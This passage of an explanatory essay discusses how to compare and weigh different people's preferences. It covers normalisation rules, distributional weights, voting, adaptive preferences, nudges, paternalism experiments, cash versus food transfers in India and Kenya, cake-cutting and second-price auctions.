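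Hausman criticizes the theory that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. He argues that anyone who takes it literally can compare people on only one scale, the *zero-one rule*, which puts the bottom of each person's ranking at 0 and the top at 1. If Ana and Tom each get the worst outcome they can conceive of, neither has any preference satisfied, so Tom can't have less satisfaction than Ana. He thinks no comparison is possible if their preferences have no top or bottom.

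But the zero-one rule gives results that few people would accept. It counts a woman who can imagine greater bliss than her neighbour as worse off in the same circumstances, because she is further from the top of her ranking. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) adds that the rule counts a man who is depressed in his favourite circumstances as no worse off than someone who is happy in hers. Hausman concludes that welfare isn't preference satisfaction, and he doesn't recommend the rule.

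Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman hasn't shown that the zero-one rule is the only option. She also argues that if a theory of welfare must provide ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories may fail too. Hedonists, for instance, still have to compare one person's pleasure with another's.

### Equal ranges or equal spreads

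People can also rescale utilities because it seems fair, without claiming to measure who is better off. Rescaling different people's utilities so that they can be added together is called *normalisation*. The first table in this section used a simple version that gives Ana and Tom the same range across the four options. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) explains that normalisation stops people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous utilities. It would limit the influence of someone who says that no sum of money could outweigh a child's life.

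Another rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from that person's average. The standard deviation is about 0.42 for Ana and 0.5 for Tom.

| | Concert (A) | Film (B) | Meal (C) | Walk (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, divided by 0.42 | 2.38 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, divided by 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

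Now the concert wins. Two of Tom's utilities are at the top of his scale and two are at the bottom, which is as spread out as a range of 1 allows. Ana's are all near the bottom, except for the concert. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives Ana's preferences 0.5/0.42, or about 1.19, times the weight of Tom's, which is above the break-even weight of 1.11.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend the standard deviation because they think it gives everyone "equal say". They concentrate on the mathematically similar problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to a theory that sorts actions into permitted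 and forbidden, and forbids lying. If both theories are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie then can't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is almost sure she should.

In their more formal argument, a person's utilities are a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Someone who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where every coordinate is equal, and has no influence on the decision. Distance from that line can therefore measure influence. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities. Before rescaling, Ana is 0.84 from the line and Tom is 1. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including equal ranges.

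They also ask how much a little extra voting power would benefit each party. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the right rule scales each party's values so that the average gap between pairs of options is the same for everyone. If the size of the benefit matters too, the rule equalises the standard deviation of each party's values across the options.

| What the rule makes equal | Ana's weight relative to Tom's | Winner |
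|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 1.00 | Film |
| Standard deviation | 1.19 | Concert |
| Average gap between two options | 1.29 | Concert |
| Average distance from the median | 1.82 | Concert |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the standard deviation because it is the only rule that both arguments support, each in the version they consider most natural. That is a reasonable way to choose between these rules, but it still depends on which idea of equal influence seems most natural.

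### Karaoke and a second concert

Both rules can change the winner when someone adds an option that shouldn't matter. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that rescaling by range depends on options that are worse for everyone. Suppose a friend suggests karaoke, which Ana rates 0 and Tom −0.25. Both would rather see the film. But adding karaoke widens Tom's range to 1.25, and rescaling it to 1 raises the concert's total to 1.2 while the film's stays at 1.1, so the concert now wins.

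The standard deviation has a similar problem with duplicates, so whoever writes the list of options affects the weights. If the band plays on Friday and Saturday, and neither Ana nor Tom cares which night they go, someone might list the concert twice. Ana's standard deviation then rises to 0.47 and Tom's falls to 0.49, so the film now wins by 2.25 to 2.11.

Tom could also change the result by lying. With the original four options, if he reports his liking for the meal as 0, his standard deviation falls to 0.43 and the film wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online account of related work, states that no efficient normalisation is immune to lying unless one party dictates the outcome.

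A harder problem is a doctor with one painkiller and two patients who each want it, one with a broken leg and one with a mild headache. With only two options, both rules produce a tie, although nearly everyone would give the painkiller to the patient with the broken leg.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid this by rescaling over all the decisions a person might face, not just the current one. Relief from a broken leg would then count for a lot, because it is large compared with most of what is at stake in the man's life. But this requires a probability for every set of options he might face, and someone would have to choose those probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people will often have little idea how a particular option compares with all the others.

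### A pound for everyone

Preferences have no common unit, so cost-benefit analysts often add up what people would pay, which can give more weight to people with higher incomes. Suppose a council can put a bus stop outside Ruth's house or Sam's. Ruth earns £60,000 a year and Sam earns £15,000, and each would give up 1% of a year's income for the stop. If that is an equal sacrifice for both, they want the stop equally, but Ruth's offer is £600 and Sam's is £150. Even if Sam wanted it three times as much and offered 3%, his offer would be £450, still less than Ruth's.

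Adding up the offers treats a pound as worth the same to Ruth and Sam. If a pound is worth four times as much to Sam as to Ruth, the sum gives his preferences a quarter of the weight of hers. The council may not have intended this weighting, but it follows from using pounds as the unit.

*Distributional weights* try to correct for it by multiplying each person's offer by a number that falls as income rises:

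weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) represents how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With a reference income of £30,000, the offers of £600 and £450 become:

| η | Ruth | Sam | Who gets the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600 | £450 | Ruth |
| 0.5 | £424 | £636 | Sam |
| 1 | £300 | £900 | Sam |

The result changes at an η of about 0.21. An η of 1 matches the assumption that 1% of income is an equal sacrifice for everyone. Sam's weighted offer is then three times Ruth's, as it should be if he wants the stop three times as much. GiveWell makes a similar assumption when it counts doubling anyone's consumption as one unit.

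Economists can estimate η from how individuals trade risks or save, but applying the result to both Ruth and Sam still requires Robbins's assumption that they have similar capacities for satisfaction. Two people on the same income also get the same weight, even if one has much higher costs because of a disability.

Some economists prefer unweighted sums because the winners could compensate the losers. If Ruth got the stop and paid Sam £500, she would be £100 better off and he would have £50 more than the stop was worth to him. This is a good argument when she actually pays him, but otherwise Sam has neither the stop nor the money.

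### One set of ballots, two winners

Voting seems to avoid the problem, because nobody has to measure how strongly anyone feels. Suppose five villagers rank a clinic, a well and a road:

| Number of villagers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clinic | Well | Road |
| 2 | Well | Road | Clinic |

When people vote on two options at a time, the clinic beats both the well and the road by 3 votes to 2. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. The clinic gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, the well gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the road gets 2, so the well wins.

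Majority comparison gives every villager's preference between the clinic and the well the same weight. The Borda count gives double weight to the preference of the two who favor the well, because they rank the road between it and the clinic. The double weight may be a sensible guess about how strongly they feel, but it could easily be wrong. The three who prefer the clinic might urgently need it while the other two barely care, or the reverse, and the ballots would look the same.

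The road also affects the result more than it should. Every villager ranks it below the well, but if the council drops it from the ballot, the clinic wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2. Comparing each pair of options by majority vote avoids this, but for some rankings it produces a cycle in which the clinic beats the well, the well beats the road, and the road beats the clinic.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can do all of the following: always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The theorem no longer applies if people's utilities are comparable, as List explains, but someone then has to supply the comparison.

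### Can any rule be neutral?

A rule can be neutral in the limited sense that its result doesn't depend on people's names. Equal ranges, equal standard deviations, majority comparison and the Borda count are all neutral in this sense. Even adding up offers is, because Ruth's £600 offer would get her the stop under any name. But none of these rules can be neutral about how much one person's preference should count against another's when the two conflict, because each rule sets those weights.

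The weights don't affect every decision, though. The film beats the meal whatever weight Ana gets, because she likes the film more and Tom likes both equally. The walk never wins. Only the choice between the concert and the film depends on the weight, and an analyst can report that the choice changes at a weight of 1.11. People who would never agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it should be above or below 1.11.

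Someone who distrusts all such comparisons might approve only changes that make nobody worse off. That rule isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever benefits from the current arrangement. If the bus stop is already outside Ruth's house, moving it to Sam's would make her worse off, so the rule would block the move unless she were compensated, however much Sam needed it.

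## When, if ever, may a person's own preferences be set aside for their good?

Equal ranges, ballots and weighted pounds all combine the preferences people already have. Those preferences sometimes seem a poor guide to welfare, because hardship has led people to want less, because they know too little about the alternatives, or because they have made a mistake. Philosophers and economists have defended each of these as a reason to set aside what people say they want.

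A good reason to look past someone's preferences may not justify overriding them, as with Bob's refusal of the feeding tube. If villagers say they are content with dirty river water, an official who doubts them could dig a well and still let them use the river.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster built an argument on the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). Utilitarians, as he describes them, judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour anyway, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster called a preference formed by adjusting to limited options an *adaptive preference*.

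On his account, the change happens without the person's awareness or control. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains it as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Someone who deliberately trains herself to live a simple life doesn't have adaptive preferences in this sense. Neither does someone who tries country life and learns that she likes it, because she will probably still like it if she moves back to the city. A man who always prefers the place where he currently lives does have adaptive preferences.

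In the 2000 book chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum argues that adjusting one's preferences to what is achievable isn't always harmful. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Like most people, she later adjusted her ambitions to what she could achieve, which was probably good for her. She thinks we can separate harmful adaptation from the harmless kind only if we have a view about what everyone is entitled to, such as health and physical safety.

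The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to deprived people, especially women. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. It found that 45.6% of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although Indian widows tend to be worse off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that if we measure welfare by dissatisfaction, we endorse whatever deprivation people have come to accept. Nussbaum adds that some of the widowers may have been unusually discontented because they missed being looked after. The survey is good evidence that self-reports can rank two groups wrongly, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from widows understating their ill health.

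More recent Indian evidence is mixed. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests and found that people greatly underreported high blood pressure and lung disease. But people often don't know they have high blood pressure until it is measured, so the gap may reflect ignorance rather than lowered expectations. Richer Indians also report more illness than poorer ones, though the poor die younger. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* found no difference by wealth, which counts against Sen's explanation.

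### Contentment or a bargain?

Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about the water and hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. She also describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that never promoted women and paid them less than men for heavier work. Jayamma didn't complain, because she knew nothing would change.

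The philosopher Serene Khader warned in 2011 that outsiders often see distorted values where women are making the best of bad options. Some invented figures show how easily this can happen. Suppose a woman earns 50 rupees a day at a kiln where men earn 80. If she complains, she has a 10% chance of getting equal pay, a 40% chance that nothing changes and a 50% chance of losing her job. Her expected wage after complaining is

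0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 28 rupees,

so she keeps quiet. She may think the pay is outrageous. Anyone who concludes from her silence that she is content, or that she lacks self-respect, has mistaken a sensible bargain for a value.

This reply doesn't cover every case. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma had no sense of being wronged. Khader still applies the idea of adaptive preferences to people whose bad conditions have led them to want things that harm them, and who would probably change their minds in better conditions. But the two explanations call for different help. The woman who has struck a bargain needs protection from being fired, which teaching her about her rights won't provide.

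Neither explanation gives much support to coercion. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds after hearing new information and arguments, and Nussbaum says they wouldn't choose to go back. She wants governments to guarantee opportunities without forcing people to use them. On her view, the village should have had clean water before anyone asked for it, but a woman who preferred the river could still go there.

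### Disabled people who say they are content

People with disabilities often rate their own lives and health higher than outsiders do, and some outsiders explain this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that these outsiders misapply the idea. Someone who dismisses a deaf man's satisfaction as adaptive must already believe that deafness is bad for him, so the dismissal can't be evidence for that belief. Barnes also points out that the same reasoning could discredit gay people who are glad to be gay in a hostile society.

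Defenders of the label can answer that some people really do get used to mistreatment. *Disability, rationality, and justice* presents this as a conflict between two dangers. Routinely distrusting people whom others already ignore is an injustice, but taking all reports of satisfaction at face value can hide injustice.

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, suggests that a preference can be a good guide to someone's interests and still be a poor guide to what society owes them. Suppose a wheelchair user has no wish to visit the upper floor of her library. She may be rational and know her own interests, but the library should still install a lift, because she has a claim to equal access even if she is content without it. Defending that claim doesn't require telling her that she is mistaken about being content.

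This works well for things that people can accept or refuse. It helps less when a health service must decide how much worse life is for someone who can't walk, because that decision requires a view about that person's interests.

### The adviser who knows everything

The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they learned more. In some philosophers' theories of welfare, a person's good is what that person would want if fully informed.

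In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. In one of his examples, taken from a newspaper advice column, a wife complains that her husband, who grew up fatherless in the Depression, is now wealthy but wears second-hand clothes and eats stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought the man's desire to save would weaken once he understood where it came from.

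Nussbaum objects that nobody can call the husband's thrift exaggerated without a view about how much people should care about money. Brandt can answer that his test needs no such view, since it only checks whether the desire fades. But then he has to accept whatever result the test gives. He rejected the aversions some people feel to collecting rubbish or marrying someone of another race, because they learned them from their culture and not from experience. Nussbaum replies that an untaught child might also lack an aversion to cruelty.

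Railton instead defines a person's good as what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want. This avoids the silly conclusion that a guidebook is no good to Ana because a fully informed Ana wouldn't need one. The fully informed Ana would still want the real Ana to read one before her holiday. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him.

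One fact settles Lonnie's case, but David Sobel argued in 1994 that the theory fails when someone compares whole ways of life. To compare them fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. For some Amish women, part of the experience is never having known any other life, and an adviser who remembers being a banker in New York can't have that experience. She could live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, but at the end she would have to remember them all to compare them, and she would judge them as the person she had become by then.

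Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. The same facts strike an anxious person and a bold one differently, so the adviser's verdict depends on her personality as well as her information. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to leave her job and tour with a band. An adviser as cautious as Ana is now might remember mainly the unpaid bills, while one whom touring had made braver might remember the applause. Both know everything, so the theory needs a way to determine which of them represents Ana.

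Ana may also have no reason to trust either of them. The adviser has lived through so much that she could have little in common with Ana. Rosati doubts that the adviser's wishes have any authority over Ana just because the adviser is an improved version of her. In Sobel's extreme case, an adviser who has experienced far richer lives might see Ana's ordinary life as many people see life after severe brain damage, and wish her dead. This is awkward for Railton, who wanted a theory on which a person's good couldn't fail to appeal to her.

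These objections are a serious problem for defining welfare, but much less of a problem for giving people relevant facts. Fatima's doctor could tell her the risk to her hearing without imagining every life she might lead. A defender could therefore settle for an adviser who knows only the facts that would change the decision at hand.

Even that adviser is imaginary, so a father who tells his daughter what she would want if she knew more is giving his own estimate, and he may be reporting what he wants for her.

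### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists have tried the more modest approach of correcting particular mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made it famous in *Nudge* (2008). A *nudge* is a change in how options appear that influences what people choose without taking any option away. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever food is most prominent, so the director influences them however she arranges the counter. She can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because that depends on the arrangement.

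According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a choice as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

This standard is easy to apply when two companies sell the same electricity at different prices. A household that picks the more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing has made a mistake by its own standards. The standard is harder to apply to snacks. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose just after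 lunch. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but the difference between the two groups doesn't show whether the healthy snack or the unhealthy one is the mistake.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method for such cases. Suppose Ana picks soup over cake wherever the canteen puts them. An analyst can rank soup above cake for her. But if she picks whichever of the cake and the apple is nearer the front, the analyst can't rank those two. He may then discard any *suspect* choice, meaning one made when something impaired her ability to notice or process information, or to do what she intended. If she took the cake when a pillar hid the apple, he discards that choice and ranks the apple first. If she could see both clearly each time, neither choice is more suspect, and he has to leave the pair unranked.

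Other economists would go further and calculate what the person would have chosen without her biases. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker (2001) discuss a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and knows her preferences only from her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would estimate how much extra weight she gives to losses and correct her answers for it.

Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of improving a patient's health by 10 points and a 40% chance of worsening it by 10. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, the operation is worth (0.6 × 10) − (2 × 0.4 × 10) = −2 to her, and she would refuse it. Her doctor leaves out the extra weight, gets 6 − 4 = +2, and operates. If her dread of getting worse is a bias, he has given her what she really wanted, but if it is one of her values, he has overridden it.

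### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and his co-authors call all these methods *preference purification*. They argue that these methods treat each person as an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Economists then try to recover the undistorted preferences. But psychologists have found no such agent, and behavioural economics began with the discovery that ordinary thinking doesn't reliably produce consistent preferences.

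Even if the agent is only a way of describing how a person would choose if she reasoned perfectly, as a defender might say, perfect reasoning needn't reveal a stable preference that she had all along. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may still not settle which is better, all things considered. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whichever is in front.

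A problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised shows the same difficulty with money. A lottery has 100 tickets, and each gamble pays according to which ticket is drawn:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

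Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. So did Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice forbids that combination. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles of each pair, so by his theory they shouldn't affect the choice. Without them, the two pairs are identical. Savage decided that he had been wrong to prefer Gamble 4, and switched to Gamble 3. Someone else could have kept Gamble 4, switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and been just as consistent, because the theory requires one of the choices to change but doesn't determine which.

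Hausman, whose endorsement of purification was one of the targets, replied by distinguishing his own view of welfare economics from the one under attack, and Infante and his co-authors accepted in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* gives a more general reply. It distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Economists can then define purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together, without supposing that anyone inside her is doing the reasoning.

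This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But Savage's case suggests that there may be several ways to make a person's attitudes consistent, and we need some other basis for choosing between them. Sometimes the person's other attitudes provide it. If a man has told his family for years that he wants to lose weight, the cafeteria director has some reason to put the fruit first.

Without such evidence, the director still has to put something at the front. She would be more honest to say she chose fruit because it is healthier than to say her customers secretly prefer it. She would then be making a judgement about what is good for them, which they could dispute.

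Even a nudge that improves someone's life may wrong them. Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that when officials exploit flaws in people's decision-making, they reduce people's control over their choices in a way that rational persuasion doesn't. This objection applies much more strongly to a nudge toward a food that works only while nobody notices it than to a clear label on that food.

### When people can restrict each other's choices

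All three arguments rely on somebody to judge which preferences are deformed, uninformed or mistaken. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how ordinary people make such judgements. In 2018 they recruited 303 people in Cologne and gave each of them power over what a later participant could choose. For each set of three payments, the person in charge decided which would be available. These were the options in one set:

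| Today | In six months | Total | How often people removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 4.3% |
| €2 | €12 | €14 | 8.3% |
| €4 | €2 | €6 | 38.9% |

The people in charge gained nothing by restricting anyone, and they could send advice instead, either in a message or by marking an option with a warning. Removing an option also couldn't spare the other person any temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available. Even so, across four sets of three options, the people in charge removed the least patient option about a third of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything.

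Most people who removed an option from someone else's choices seem to have meant well. They said the smaller set was better for the other person 65% of the time, and worse about 26% of the time. They also took some account of the other person's own view, and were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were happy being impatient.

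But the participants apparently restricted others because they disapproved of impatience in general, not to correct the mistake behavioural economists usually have in mind, which is giving too much weight to whatever is immediate. In some rounds the researchers delayed every payment by a week, so that nothing was immediate. The participants then chose more patiently for themselves but didn't relax their restrictions on others.

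Ambuehl and colleagues then compared two kinds of projection. Someone who often gives in to temptation might assume that others share her weakness, and restrict them for the same reasons she would want to be restricted. If so, impatient people would be the strictest. Or she might assume that others share her ideals, or ought to, in which case patient people would be the strictest. To test this, the researchers had measured everyone's patience online several days earlier, using different questions.

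Patience had no effect on whether people were willing to restrict others, but among those who did, more patient people set stricter limits. The average limit on what the other person could take today was about €3, and the most patient set it about €1 lower than the least patient did. When everyone had to pick a single option for the other person, the gap was about €1.60.

They also projected their own behaviour onto others. The least patient participants expected a person choosing freely to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient participants expected. Because of this projection, patient participants tended not to realise that their stricter limits would constrain more people than other participants' limits would. In the most patient quarter, 29.5% underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% in the least patient quarter. Telling participants how others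 had chosen didn't reduce the projection.

The sums were small and the participants came from one German city. Removing the option of €6 in two instalments may also have done little harm, since it is hard to see why anyone would choose it over €15 in six months unless he badly needed cash that day. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions helped. Their finding about projection is troubling either way, because people with the same information about a stranger imposed different limits on him depending on their own tastes.

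The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies. The researchers asked participants about taxes in Switzerland, which they wouldn't normally have to pay. On a scale from −2 for strong opposition to 2 for strong support, smokers' support for a higher tobacco tax was about 0.9 points lower than non-smokers'. People who often drank heavily were less supportive of a higher alcohol tax. If participants had been projecting their own weaknesses, the heavy drinkers should have supported it most. The non-smokers may well be right that a higher tax would be good for smokers, but how easily they do without cigarettes themselves is no evidence for it.

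## Can people state their values themselves, so that nobody has to guess?

The people in charge in Cologne restricted strangers partly according to their own tastes. One way to avoid this is to let others act on their own values. A donor can give money instead of food, and a seller can hold an auction instead of estimating what a buyer would pay. These arrangements remove some of the guessing, but only under certain conditions.

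### Cash or rice

GiveDirectly's *Cash, goods, or services* quotes a Kenyan man who had received cash from GiveDirectly and a pig pen from another charity. He said, "If I had wanted a pig pen, I would have just bought one."

Standard economic theory supports him, since it implies that cash is never worse for a family than free goods of the same price. Suppose a family buys 15 kg of rice a month and the government gives it 5 kg. It can buy 5 kg less and spend the savings on anything it likes, so the free rice is as good as its price in cash. A family that wants only 3 kg would do better with cash, unless it can easily sell the other 2 kg. Gadenne and Singhal (2024), in *The Form of Transfers*, report that 93% of Indian households were like the first family between 2003 and 2012, so they should have been indifferent between rice and cash.

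Yet many Indians aren't indifferent. In 2011 a team that included the economists Reetika Khera and Jean Drèze asked 1,227 poor rural households whether they would rather have cash than the cheap grain sold in government ration shops. Two-thirds preferred the grain, as Khera (2014) reported in *Cash vs. in-kind transfers*. The team's letter to the prime minister, published as Kafila's *Dear Manmohan Singh* (2011), included provisional figures for each state:

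| State | Share of their grain quota that households got | Preferred food | Preferred cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 99% | 91% | 6% |
| Tamil Nadu | 92% | 71% | 11% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 77% | 42% | 34% |
| Bihar | 45% | 21% | 54% |
| All nine states | 84% | 67% | 18% |

People mostly wanted food rather than cash where the ration shops worked. Some worried that their family would waste the money. Others lived far from a bank or a market, or expected traders to raise prices once the ration shops closed. A man quoted in Outlook India's *Food Vs Cash* predicted that the government would increase the payments "only when elections are due".

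If rice costs 32 rupees a kilo, a cash payment of 160 rupees buys 5 kg. If the price rises to 40 rupees, the same payment buys only 4 kg, while a 5 kg ration is unchanged. *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance* (2022) argues that food can therefore be better than cash for poor households. A government could raise cash payments along with local prices, but it would have to know those prices.

These households were choosing between two ways of getting help, so we can learn little from their answers about how much they value rice compared with other things. The team also opposed a quick move to cash, which might have influenced the answers, though the results from Bihar went against its position.

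Habit affects the answers too. Gadenne and Singhal describe an experiment in Ecuador that randomly assigned households to receive cash, food or vouchers. Most people in every group wanted to keep receiving what they already had, including 77% of the cash group and 55% of the food group. When GiveDirectly surveyed 428 of its recipients in Kenya, 95% preferred cash, but all of them had just received cash from GiveDirectly.

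Habit can't easily explain what happened in the Indian state of Karnataka. In July 2023 the state began paying people 170 rupees a month in place of 5 kg of rice. By December about 80% of recipients wanted the rice instead, according to a government survey reported in *Annabhagya beneficiaries prefer rice over cash, reveals survey* (Udayavani, 2023). The state went back to rice in February 2025. That October, the food minister cited another survey, in which 90% preferred pulses, cooking oil, sugar and salt to the extra rice (*Beyond rice*, South First, 2025). By September 2026 the state had cancelled its tender for the new food kits and was reworking the scheme, according to IBC World News. The two surveys don't conflict, because preferring rice to cash doesn't mean preferring rice to other foods.

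### Whose preference is it?

Abbink, Datt and colleagues (2024), in *Deadweight Losses or Gains from In-kind Transfers*, offered real rice and real money to 250 households in poor neighbourhoods of Nashik, a city in western India. All of them already bought at least 5 kg of rice a month. The person who usually bought it, nearly always a woman, made nine choices, each between 5 kg of rice, worth 160 rupees in local shops, and a different sum of money, from 50 to 500 rupees. She then drew a number from a bag to determine which choice counted. Both rice and cash came as vouchers for the same shop, so the distance to a bank couldn't affect the result.

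On average, the women valued the rice at 179 rupees, more than it cost, but their valuations varied widely. About a third took the cash every time, even when it was only 50 rupees, and 14% took the rice every time, even when offered 500 rupees. In 55% of cases the woman valued the rice at 150 rupees or less, so a minority who strongly preferred rice raised the average above the market price.

Women in households headed by men valued the rice at 190 rupees, compared with 151 in households headed by women. Abbink and colleagues think this is because a wife often pays for food out of her own budget while her husband controls much of the other money. In that case, free rice saves her 160 rupees, and if she controlled only half of any cash, she would need 320 rupees to gain as much. Her husband would prefer even a small sum of cash to the rice. Her choice therefore shows what one member of the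 family wants, and the researchers warn against treating her gain as a gain for the whole household.

### Does getting what they want help people?

In *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (2019), Shapiro asked people in Kenya how much cash would be worth as much to them as farm training, subsidised farm supplies or poultry. He then randomly assigned each person to receive one of these programmes or cash equal to its cost. Six months later, people who had received what they valued most were no better off than the others in consumption, food security, assets or psychological wellbeing.

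This result will disappoint anyone who expects recipients to know best what will improve their lives, but the programmes and the cash had similar effects on average, so there may have been little to gain from choosing well. Shapiro also found that cash made people feel more autonomous and respected, which is a reason to give it even if recipients choose no better than donors would.

His other study, *Exploring Recipient Preferences and Allocation Mechanisms in the Distribution of Development Aid*, shows how hard it would be for a donor to guess. People placed very different values on the same 14 programmes, and neither their poverty nor their apparent need for a programme predicted how much they valued it. But cash also has limits, because a family can't buy a road on its own. In Shapiro's simulations, voting on what to provide benefited recipients more than cash did once the budget was large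 enough.

### Cutting a cake

*Divide and choose* is a procedure for two people who have to share something. One of them cuts it into two pieces, and the other picks a piece.

Suppose Ana and Tom share a cake that is half chocolate and half lemon, and each values the whole cake at 100 points. Ana gives the chocolate half 80 points and the lemon 20, while Tom gives the chocolate 40 and the lemon 60. If Ana knows nothing about Tom's tastes, she can protect herself by cutting the cake into two pieces she values equally. One piece is five-eighths of the chocolate (50 points), and the other is the rest of the chocolate with all the lemon (30 + 20 = 50). Tom chooses the second piece, which is worth 15 + 60 = 75 to him. Each gets at least half the cake's value by their own measure, though neither has told the other how they value it.

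Ana can do better if she knows that Tom prefers lemon, by cutting between the flavours.

| Ana's cut | Ana gets | Tom gets |
|---|---|---|
| Two pieces equally good to her | 50 | 75 |
| Between the flavours, and Tom prefers lemon | 80 | 60 |
| Between the flavours, but Tom gives chocolate 60 and lemon 40 | 20 | 60 |

She could even move a tenth of the lemon half to the chocolate piece. Tom would still take the lemon, now worth 54 to him, and Ana would get 82. So a divider who knows the chooser's values can still use them to take most of the benefit. But a divider who is wrong about those values ends up with less than half, as in the last row, while the chooser never does.

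The procedure also assumes that Ana and Tom should have equal shares. If Tom hasn't eaten all day and Ana has just had dinner, half each may be unfair, and the procedure wouldn't reveal that.

### An auction that rewards honesty

A concert ticket can't be cut in half, but its owner can auction it. In a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits a secret bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a ticket is worth £25 to Ana:

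| Ana's bid | If the best rival bid is £20 | If the best rival bid is £30 |
|---|---|---|
| £18 | She loses and misses a £5 gain | She loses |
| £25 | She wins, pays £20 and gains £5 | She loses |
| £35 | She wins, pays £20 and gains £5 | She wins, pays £30 and is £5 worse off |

Ana can't do better than bid £25, whatever the others bid, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. She can bid without guessing what her rivals think, and the seller doesn't have to guess the most she would pay. People in the Nashik draw also did best by being honest, for the same reason.

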